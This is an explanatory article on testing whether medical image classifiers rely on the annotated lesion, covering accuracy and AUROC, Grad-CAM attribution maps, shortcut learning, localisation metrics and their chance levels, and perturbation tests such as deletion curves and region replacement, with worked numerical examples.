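# Does an accurate image classifier use the annotated region? What localisation metrics show

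## Accuracy, attribution maps and annotated regions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. Developers judge them mainly by how often they are right. In medicine, where errors can do serious harm, people also want to know whether a classifier is right because of the thing a specialist would point to. This means asking whether it uses the annotated region, which is the part of the image that a person has marked, with a box or outline, as showing the class.

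In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI slices. Its accuracy on pituitary tumours was about 95%. An attribution map is meant to show which parts of an image contributed to the prediction, and only about 3% of the network's map fell on the tumour that radiologists had outlined. How low that is depends partly on how much of the image the tumour covers. The network may use something other than the tumour, the map may not accurately show what the network uses, or the outline may leave out part of the evidence.

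### Labels and outlines

Many classifiers learn from image-level labels, which give a yes or no for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error between its output and these labels. The error calculation doesn't refer to any location in the image, so the network can base its decision on anything in the image that lowers the error, including the borders or lettering in a corner.

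Accuracy measures how often a classifier's predictions agree with the labels, which are often second-hand. ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) states that software extracted its 14 disease labels from the text of radiology reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody verified these labels image by image. A report may state which lung has collapsed, but the label records only "pneumothorax", meaning air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. In PadChest, a similar Spanish collection, Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull whose labels included lung diseases.

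Outlines take longer to produce, because a specialist has to go through the images one at a time. For the SIIM-ACR collection, a radiologist traced each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. Experienced radiologists did the same for the tumours in the brain dataset, which has 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Developers can train a network on these outlines or hold them back from the network as a reference, as Akter and colleagues did. An outline records where the finding is, but not everything else in the image that bears on the diagnosis.

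### What accuracy and AUROC count

Accuracy is the share of test images, held out from training, on which the predicted class matches the label. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

When one class is rare, accuracy overstates how well a classifier performs. In Pedersen and colleagues' PadChest test set, 82 of 21,770 images are labelled pneumothorax, so a program that answers "no" for every image would be 99.6% accurate.

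AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem by using the classifier's scores. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the classifier scores positive cases below negative ones more often than above them. The program that always answers "no" gives every image the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes AUROC as unstable on very small test sets.

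### Attribution maps and Grad-CAM

An attribution map gives each location in an image a score meant to express how much that location contributed to a prediction. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) treats "saliency map" and "attribution map" as synonyms. The everyday word is "heatmap". The attribution mass of an area is the sum of the positive scores within it. The 3% above is the tumour's share of the total attribution mass.

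Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, is among the most widely used methods for making such maps. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. For a class $c$ it consists of two formulas:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

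The calculation starts with the feature maps $A^k$. For each image, every convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, one per filter, with high values where the image matches that filter's pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects and the grids still preserve position. In VGG-16, a standard network, each of these grids measures 14 by 14.

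To get the weight for feature map $k$, Grad-CAM averages the derivative $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ over all $Z$ positions. The score $y^c$ is the network's raw output for the class, before it is converted to a probability. The derivative is the rate at which this score changes as the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of the feature map increases. Averaging discards where in the grid the score was most sensitive, so the positions in the finished map come only from the feature maps.

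The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results at each location, and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU. For example, if two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −1, a location where their values are 4 and 1 has a total of 2 − 1 = 1, which it keeps as its score. A location where their values are 1 and 3 has a total of 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so its score is 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals because those locations probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps localised objects less well without this step.

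Finally, interpolation stretches the small grid to the size of the image. On an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. Akhtar attributes the poor resolution of such maps to this stretching.

Grad-CAM computes its map from one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. It does not alter the image and record how the output changes.

### Three separate claims

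Someone who shows a correct prediction next to a heatmap may be making any of these claims:

- The prediction is correct. Checking this takes the output and the label.
- The map falls inside the annotated region. Checking this takes the map and the outline.
- The prediction depends on the region, meaning that the output changes when the content of the region changes. Checking this takes altered images.

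An attribution map that lines up with a lesion does not show that the classifier depends on the lesion. Akter and colleagues point out that a classifier may use evidence both inside and outside the lesion, and that the pixels where heat is concentrated are not necessarily the most influential. A map is faithful if it shows what the classifier's output depends on, and this needs a separate test.

Accuracy does not establish dependence either, because the only information it uses about the classifier is its outputs on the test images. Any other classifier with the same outputs has the same accuracy, the same AUROC and the same value of every other measure that compares outputs with labels. Dependence concerns the classifier's output on the same scans with the region altered, which are not in the test set.

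### A worked example

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 scans. Half show a lesion, and each of those also has a small metal marker in the corner, because the ward that treats the disease uses one. The other 500 have neither. Classifier A responds only to the lesion and B only to the marker. C starts with a score of 0.1, adds 0.3 for a lesion and 0.5 for a marker, and predicts "lesion" if the total is above 0.5.

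On the hospital's scans all three give 0.9 to every lesion case and 0.1 to every other. Accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1 for each of them, and no amount of further testing on scans of this sort will separate them. Now take 400 new scans, 100 of each possible combination:

| Classifier | Lesion and marker | Lesion only | Marker only | Neither | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lesion) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | 1 |
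| B (marker) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| C (both) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.75 |

On the 200 scans that have a lesion or a marker but not both, B and C are wrong every time and their AUROC is 0. C still depends on the lesion. Among scans with a marker, it ranks every scan with a lesion above every scan without one, and it does the same among scans without a marker. It gets the 200 scans wrong because the marker affects its score more than the lesion does.

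Real networks behave much like C. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows on the X-ray, so drain and disease tend to appear together. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. Over ten training runs on images from CheXpert, another chest X-ray collection, a standard network averaged an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together and 0.226 where each appeared without the other. The whole test set had only 100 images, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. On SIIM-ACR the figures were 0.991 and 0.496, even though the pairing in training was far from perfect.

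Kina and Petersen then adjusted the CheXpert network's scores separately for images with and without a drain, and both AUROCs moved to about 0.73. So the network had learned something about the disease itself, but the drain's effect on the scores had hidden this.

### Shortcuts

The marker and the drain are shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the label in the available data but that the task's designers did not intend as evidence. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word for decision rules that rely on such cues and do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the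 moons were smaller. It learned location, and its performance fell to chance on test images where location no longer predicted the shape.

An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), careful examination showed that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he saw no face.

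*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known machine-learning case of a classifier that was accurate for the wrong reason. The classifier had excellent test accuracy on horse photographs, but its heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. This suggested that the classifier was using the tag, and editing the pictures confirmed it. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy did not reveal this because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags.

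Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps to find a shortcut in a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses in image-search results. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and gender was a useful cue in the training images because 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the training set included more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test was 90%.

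Ordinary test sets can hide a shortcut that nobody planted. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a published type of pneumothorax classifier on ChestX-ray14 and got an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The drained cases dominated the average because they made up 80% of the positives, although the untreated patients are the ones a warning would help. Untreated cases may also be harder to see, which could explain some of the drop.

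When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks repeatedly while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of specific behaviour. In other cases, one rule fits better than the rest. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the photograph. If it does, the most accurate classifier possible on such data has to use the ink.

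An image classifier's only input is the pixels, so if it clearly beats chance on held-out images, the pixels contain information about the label and the classifier uses some of it. This shows that the classifier depends on the annotated region only if nothing outside the region predicts the label. That condition fails for pneumothorax on chest X-rays, because chest drains outside the annotated region also predict the label.

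## How localisation metrics work and what they give by chance

Researchers check whether an attribution map falls inside the annotated region by computing a localisation score from the map and the region's outline. They developed most of these scores to compare attribution methods on photographs, where a box marks a dog or a bicycle. Five scores are common, and they can give conflicting results for the same map. Computing them doesn't involve changing the image, so they don't test whether the classifier depends on the annotated region.

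In the formulas below, an image has $N$ pixels and $R_p$ is the map's score at pixel $p$, with negative scores set to zero. The annotated region $G$ contains $|G|$ pixels, so it covers a share $a=|G|/N$ of the image.

### Five ways to score a map

The simplest is the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. It uses only the highest point of the map. If that point lies on the annotated object, the image counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss:

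$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}.$$

This metric depends only on whether the map's peak is in the right place. In the original experiments, the researchers requested the map for a class they knew was in the picture, whether or not the classifier would have predicted it, so a hit is not evidence that the prediction was correct.

Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. It is the attribution mass inside the region divided by the total:

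$$M=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N}R_p}.$$

The name comes from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. *Score-CAM* (2019) had already introduced the same ratio for boxes, as the "energy-based pointing game", and Akhtar notes that the "attribution localisation" of Kohlbrenner and colleagues is also the same measure. The score depends on how much of the mass falls inside the region, not on how it is arranged there, so a map with all its mass on one annotated pixel scores a perfect 1.

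Arras and colleagues also introduced relevance rank accuracy, which depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. If $T$ is the set of the $|G|$ highest-scoring pixels in the image, then

$$\text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|G|}.$$

Rank accuracy reaches 100% only if every pixel in the region scores higher than every pixel outside it, but the margin doesn't matter. If a region covers 2% of the image and each of its pixels scores 1, while every other pixel scores 0.5, rank accuracy is 100% even though the region holds only about 4% of the mass.

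Intersection over union needs a threshold $t$, which turns the map into an area $S=\{p: R_p\ge t\}$. The score is then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}.$$

Arras and colleagues credit this approach to the paper that introduced class saliency maps. IoU depends on how well the thresholded map matches the annotated region in size and shape as well as position. Differences between scores on the same side of the threshold don't affect it. Arras and colleagues criticise IoU for favouring maps that cover the whole object, when a classifier may need only part of it.

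Enrichment divides the region's share of the mass by its share of the image:

$$E=\frac{M}{a}.$$

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses this ratio because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change $M$ even if the classifier behaved identically. The region in that paper is the whole thorax, not a lesion. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio to annotated objects and tumours and calls it "lift".

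### A worked example

Take an image of 16 cells in which an expert has marked two, shown in bold:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | **5** | **1** | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The highest value, 5, is in an annotated cell, so the pointing game records a hit. The annotated cells hold 5 + 1 = 6 of a total mass of 40, so relevance mass accuracy is 15%. Two cells are annotated, so rank accuracy uses the two highest values, the 5 and one of the 4s. The 5 is inside the region and every 4 is outside, so rank accuracy is 50%.

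For IoU, the threshold is 2.5, half the maximum. Nine cells pass, and only one of them is annotated. The union of these nine cells and the two annotated cells contains ten cells, so IoU is 1/10. The annotated region covers 2/16 = 12.5% of the image, so enrichment is 0.15/0.125 = 1.2.

Compare this scattered map with a compact one that gives 8 to each annotated cell, 9 to the cell just below one of them, and 0 to the rest:

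| Metric | Scattered map | Compact map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit 12.5% of the time |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 15% | 64% | 12.5% |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 50% | 50% | 12.5% on average |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| Enrichment | 1.2 | 5.12 | 1 |

A uniform map has no highest point, so its pointing-game and rank figures assume random tie-breaking. The scattered map scores higher than the compact map in the pointing game, even though most people would call the compact map better. The scattered map's IoU is lower than that of the uniform map, which contains no information.

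Real maps show the same pattern. *G-CAME* (2023) tested D-RISE, a method that explains object detectors by masking random parts of the image. The peak of the D-RISE map fell inside the correct box 86% of the time, but the box held only 18.4% of the map's mass. For the method the paper proposes, the figures were 98% and more than 65%.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* compares two versions of its method. The plain version maps the evidence for a class such as "elephant", and the contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from that map. On VOC07, a standard set of photographs, with the same type of network, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain version 79.3%. When the task was to draw a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around the main object in ImageNet pictures, the contrastive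 version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%. The contrastive maps tend to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to score a hit in the pointing game but not to draw a box around the whole object.

### What a low score could mean

As with the brain tumours, a low score may be due to the classifier rather than the map. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) used the sums of attribution inside and outside a box to measure how much a classifier uses context. Most later work uses nearly the same arithmetic to grade attribution methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that the annotation is a proxy for the evidence, and that a faithful map will score lower if the classifier uses context.

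Arras and colleagues avoided the problem by generating 10,000 scenes in which they knew where the evidence was. Each scene had 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and they asked a network questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The background of a hospital X-ray may contain information about the answer, but the background of these scenes does not, so mass that falls on it lowers the map's score.

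High scores are ambiguous too. Akhtar points out that a method always favouring the foreground would score well on these metrics whatever the classifier was doing. *Score-CAM* reports that its maps could localise objects even when the classifier performed badly, although the maps became less noisy when further training raised a network's accuracy from 22% to 90%.

### The chance level

If every pixel has the same score, the region's share of the mass equals its share of the image. So a relevance mass accuracy of 3% is hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. It is 1.5 times the even share (an enrichment of 1.5) if the region covers 2% of the image, but only 0.15 times the even share if the region covers 20%. The 3% that Akter and colleagues found for pituitary tumours also has to be compared with the share of the image that the tumours cover.

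A point placed at random hits the region with probability $a$, so the pointing game has the same chance level. For IoU it depends on the size of the predicted area as well. If that area covers a share $b$ of the image and its position is unrelated to the region, the overlap averages $ab$ and IoU is roughly

$$\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 10%, the IoU expected by chance is about 0.05. An IoU of 0.2 would be about four times that, even though it seems low.

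Large objects make photographs a poor test for the same reason. *Score-CAM* reports that the object fills most of the picture in many ImageNet photographs, and it excludes every image where the object covers more than half. On 500 of the remaining images, Grad-CAM put 48.1% of its mass in the box and Score-CAM put 63.7%. *IS-CAM* (2020) repeated the measurement with the same type of network on 2,000 random images and got 42.7% for Grad-CAM and 43.1% for Score-CAM. Object size can't easily explain the lower figures, since random images include the large objects that inflate the score. Some other detail of the set-up must matter, and Score-CAM's lead fell from 15.6 points to 0.4.

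Enrichment, or lift, makes it easier to compare images with regions of different sizes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues trained a classifier of brain MRI slices that reached 97.9% accuracy, and its Grad-CAM maps had a lift of 1.65 on the tumours. If a tumour covers 4% of the slice, 6.6% of the map's mass falls on it, which is above chance but leaves more than nine-tenths of the mass outside the tumour.

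Enrichment cannot exceed $1/a$. A perfect map scores 50 on a region that covers 2% of the image, 5 on one that covers 20%, and 2 on one that covers half. An enrichment of 1.8 is close to perfect for the largest of these regions but poor for the smallest, so reports of enrichment should still include the region's size.

A coarse map also limits the score a method can reach in the pointing game. After interpolation, the peak of a Grad-CAM map lies at the centre of one of the grid's cells, so it can miss a small lesion that lies between these centres. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a target needs to span about two cells in each direction, or four cells in all, for the peak to land on it reliably. Four cells cover 2% of the image on a 14 by 14 grid and 8% on a 7 by 7 grid. If the target is smaller than that, a miss may reflect the alignment of the grid.

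### Centre bias and position controls

A uniform map gives every location equal weight, but photographers usually put their subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* therefore includes a baseline that points at the centre of every image without running any network. This baseline scored 69.5% on VOC07. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the attribution methods compared, scored lower on one network, at 68.1%. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre baseline scored 27.7%.

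The researchers also tested a harder subset, in which objects of the target class covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object was present. Always pointing to the centre still scored 42.6% on the VOC07 images in this subset, while a random point would have hit less than 25% of the time, before allowing for the 15-pixel margin the researchers added around each object. Choosing small objects therefore reduced the centre bias but did not remove it.

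This bias is stronger in medical images. Technicians position patients in a standard way, so the heart sits in nearly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray. A map that always highlighted the lower middle of the chest, whatever the image showed, would score well at locating an enlarged heart.

A position control tests for this. It keeps the size of the predicted box and changes only where the box sits. Someone who wants to run one can proceed as follows:

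1. Turn each map into a box and compute its IoU with the annotated box.
2. Move the box to another position, without resizing it, and compute IoU again.
3. Compare the two averages over many images.

If the original boxes score clearly higher, their positions carry information about the individual image. If they don't, the score comes from the size of the boxes and where findings usually are.

The result depends on which alternative position the predicted box is compared with. A random position is easy to beat, the centre of the image is harder, and the average position of the same finding in other patients' images is usually harder still. Comparing the box with that average tests whether it locates the finding better than one could without seeing the image.

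The box size has to stay fixed because IoU is sensitive to it. Suppose the annotated box has area $A$ and the predicted box is $r$ times as large. The overlap is at most $A$ and the union is at least $rA$, so IoU cannot exceed $1/r$. A predicted box with four times the annotated area therefore fails the usual threshold of 0.5 even if it is centred on the annotated box. Comparing it with a smaller box in the middle of the image would confuse the effect of size with the effect of position.

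Very large predicted boxes also make the position control less sensitive. If the annotated box measures 20 by 20 pixels and the predicted box 40 by 40, IoU is 0.25 whenever the predicted box contains the annotated one. The predicted box can therefore move up to 10 pixels in any direction from the centred position without changing the score. With such boxes, the control may give a weak result only because these shifts don't change IoU.

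### Choices that move the score

Papers that report the same metric often compute it differently, for example in how they treat negative attributions. Grad-CAM discards negative totals, but many other methods also produce negative scores, which mark evidence against the class. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, count only positive attribution, both in the region and in the total. Other researchers take absolute values. Suppose the four zeros in the scattered map above were originally scores of −6. With absolute values, the total mass rises from 40 to 64, the region's share falls from 15% to 9.4%, and enrichment falls from 1.2 to 0.75. The highest value now lies outside the region, so the hit becomes a miss.

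Colour images raise a similar question, because some methods give each pixel a separate score for red, green and blue. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine these scores, so they tried ten. They reported the best result for each attribution method and metric, which treats the methods equally but makes every reported score a best case.

The threshold matters at least as much. Raising it on the scattered map from 50% to 90% of the maximum leaves only the peak, and IoU rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use half the maximum and also report results at 0.3 and 0.7 of it, so readers can see whether the ranking holds. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* sets the threshold at a multiple of the map's average value and uses separate images to pick the best multiple for each method, which ranged from 0 to 5. This tuning uses the annotations, so the score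 no longer describes a map that someone would get without them.

In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), the method that scores highest depends on the threshold. The paper uses a stricter pointing game that includes all the strongest pixels up to a chosen share of the map's total. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper relative of Grad-CAM, scored highest at shares below 67%, and the paper's own method did from 67% upwards.

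Researchers often turn a map into a box by drawing the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel above the threshold. For the scattered map thresholded at half its maximum, that rectangle covers twelve cells, including both annotated ones. This raises IoU from 0.10 for the above-threshold cells alone to 2/12, or 0.17. The rule can also lower IoU, because one stray pixel in a corner can stretch the box across the image. Using only the largest connected patch avoids this but loses part of any finding that appears in two places.

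The choice of average also affects the score, but is easier to overlook. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes the pointing game as an average over classes, as in the original version. Suppose a test set has 90 images of one disease with a hit rate of 90%, and 10 images of another with a hit rate of 20%. The average over images is 83% and the average over classes is 55%. In an average over images, a large class can hide a failure on a small one, as the drained cases did in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' pneumothorax test.

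When enrichment is averaged across images, dividing before or after averaging can change the conclusion. Suppose two maps each put 10% of their mass in the annotated region, which covers 2% of one image and 20% of the other. The enrichments are 5 and 0.5, which average 2.75, well above chance. Dividing the average mass by the average area instead gives 10/11, or 0.91, slightly below chance. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report medians for lift because a few very high values would dominate a mean.

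Finally, researchers choose which images to score. Many leave out wrong predictions, on the grounds that a map for a wrong answer need not fall on the finding. Leaving them out can greatly raise or lower the result. On X-rays from one hospital, Chapagai and colleagues found that restricting the pointing game to findings the classifier had detected raised the hit rate of a convolutional network from 54% to 69%, but lowered that of a vision transformer from 37% to 15%. Researchers must also decide how to handle blank maps, whose mass share is 0/0. Arras and colleagues discard them, while Chapagai and colleagues give them an enrichment of 1.

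### How wide the annotation is

Two specialists can agree about where a lesion is and still draw outlines of different widths. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, tested how much this matters for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They trained a network on severity grades alone. The network compares small patches of the retina with learned lesion patterns and computes the grade only from these comparisons, which also serve as its attribution map.

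The outlines of microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, differ in size across the three test collections. After the researchers resized all images to the same width, the median outlined area was 12 square pixels in DDR, 21 in IDRiD and 78 in FGADR. Real differences between patients may explain some of this, but a sixfold difference suggests that annotators also drew the outlines differently.

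Zhang and colleagues measured localisation with an AUROC that compares the map's scores at annotated and unannotated locations. They then widened the outlines of the microaneurysms by up to 12 pixels on every side and left the maps alone. For comparison they used Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network:

| Collection | Map | Original outlines | Widened by 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | Learned lesion patterns | 0.852 | 0.641 |
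| DDR | Grad-CAM | 0.840 | 0.826 |
| IDRiD | Learned lesion patterns | 0.859 | 0.672 |
| IDRiD | Grad-CAM | 0.624 | 0.604 |

The lesion-pattern maps have narrow peaks, so most of the added margin has low scores but now counts as lesion. Grad-CAM's broad patches already cover the margin. On DDR, widening the annotated regions by only 3 pixels reversed the order, with 0.773 for the lesion patterns and 0.837 for Grad-CAM. Relevance mass accuracy would instead have risen or stayed the same for both maps, because enlarging a region cannot reduce the relevance inside it.

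The researchers also scored the maps with a tolerance. They gave each cell on a 128 by 128 grid the highest score within four cells of it, and excluded unannotated cells within four cells of a lesion. On FGADR, this raised the AUROC of the lesion-pattern maps for microaneurysms from 0.532, barely above chance, to 0.723. For hard exudates, which are deposits of fat and protein, the lesion-pattern maps rose from 0.710 to 0.911, while Grad-CAM on the ordinary network rose from 0.738 to 0.742. The tolerance therefore moved the lesion-pattern maps from behind Grad-CAM to well ahead of it on hard exudates, with no change to either network.

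Widening the outlines favours broad maps and tolerance favours narrow ones, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could decide which method wins. Zhang and colleagues report both, and they caution that the tolerance test changes the map and the set of comparison cells at the same time. They also note that outline size doesn't explain every poor result. Haemorrhage outlines are about the same size in FGADR as in IDRiD, yet the lesion-pattern maps scored only 0.554 on FGADR haemorrhages and remained below Grad-CAM even with the tolerance.

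## How to measure whether a prediction depends on a region

Researchers test whether a prediction depends on a region by altering the image and recording how the classifier's output changes. Deletion, insertion, IROF and occlusion correlation use the altered images to score an attribution map. Region replacement measures how much the classifier depends on the annotated region without using a map.

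### Tests that grade a map

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves because localisation metrics penalise a map that correctly shows that a classifier relies on context, such as the road under a car.

A deletion curve takes three steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Replace them with a fill, such as grey, a few at a time in that order, and run the classifier after each step.
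3. Plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ equal steps and $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the area is

$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_c(x^{(k-1)})+p_c(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

A low deletion score is good, because the probability fell soon after the top-ranked pixels were removed. Insertion starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, and their scores are not comparable with those from full curves.

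Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so losing one of them rarely matters. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, therefore remove whole segments. IROF stands for "iterative removal of features". It divides the image into coherent patches, ranks them by their average attribution, and replaces them one by one with the average colour of the dataset. It then divides the curve by its starting value and takes the area above it:

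$$\text{IROF}=1-\text{area under }\frac{p_c(x^{(l)})}{p_c(x^{(0)})},$$

where $l$ counts the segments removed. The result is averaged over many images, and higher is better.

Occlusion correlation covers one cell of a grid at a time. For each cell $j$, it records the drop in the class score, $d_j$, and the sum of the map's scores in that cell, $m_j$. The result is the Pearson correlation

$$r=\frac{\sum_j(m_j-\bar m)(d_j-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_j(m_j-\bar m)^2\,\sum_j(d_j-\bar d)^2}},$$

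which is 1 if the map's scores rise in exact proportion to the drops. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a more general version that covers random sets of pixels instead of grid cells.

### A deletion curve with numbers

Classifier C from the hospital example starts at 0.1 and adds 0.3 for a lesion and 0.5 for a marker. We divide a scan that has both into five equal patches, one with the lesion, one with the marker and three with plain tissue. We assume that filling a patch removes its evidence and does nothing else.

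One map gives 5 to the lesion, 2 to each plain patch and 0 to the marker. Deletion fills the lesion first, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The score stays at 0.6 as the three plain patches are filled, then drops to 0.1 when the marker is filled. The averages of neighbouring points are 0.75, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.35. They add up to 2.9, so the deletion score is 2.9/5 = 0.58.

The table compares this map with two others of the same classifier on the same scan:

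| Map: lesion, marker, each plain patch | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | IROF | Occlusion correlation | Drop when the lesion is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 2 | hit | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.3 |
| 5, 4, 0 | hit | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 3, 5, 0 | miss | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.3 |

The map whose peak misses the lesion correctly scores best on all four tests, because the marker affects this classifier more than the lesion does. The last column is the same for every map because it describes the classifier. A good deletion score means that the map ranks the evidence well, wherever in the image that evidence is.

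### Replacing the annotated region

The direct test fills the annotated region $G$ and records the change in the class score. Any edit may disturb the classifier, so a careful version also fills $m$ regions of the same shape elsewhere and subtracts their average effect:

$$D=\big[f_c(x)-f_c(x_{G})\big]-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[f_c(x)-f_c(x_{G_j})\big],$$

where $x_G$ is the image with $G$ filled. If $D$ is clearly above zero, the classifier depends on the region more than on other parts of the image of that size.

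Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, applied this test to networks that separate malignant from benign lesions on mammograms. He filled each lesion and a 5 mm margin from the surrounding tissue, and compared the effect with that of filling up to five regions elsewhere in the breast. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the cancers in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. $D$, computed from calibrated raw scores, was also 0.34 lower in dense breasts. Adjusting for lesion type and other differences between the cases reduced the gap to 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.46). The poorer localisation therefore seems to come partly from the classifiers relying less on lesions in dense breasts, and not only from the maps.

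The position of the comparison region matters. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares blacking out the radiologist's box with blacking out a rectangle of the same size, either in a corner of the X-ray or at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. The mirrored rectangle is the stricter control because a corner often contains little anatomy.

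The result also depends on which output the researcher records. Classifier C still predicts "lesion" without the lesion in the image, because its score of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. Counting changed predictions would therefore show no dependence. Probabilities can also hide an effect. In a two-class network, a fall in the raw score from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. Jaheen used raw scores, which don't flatten out this way.

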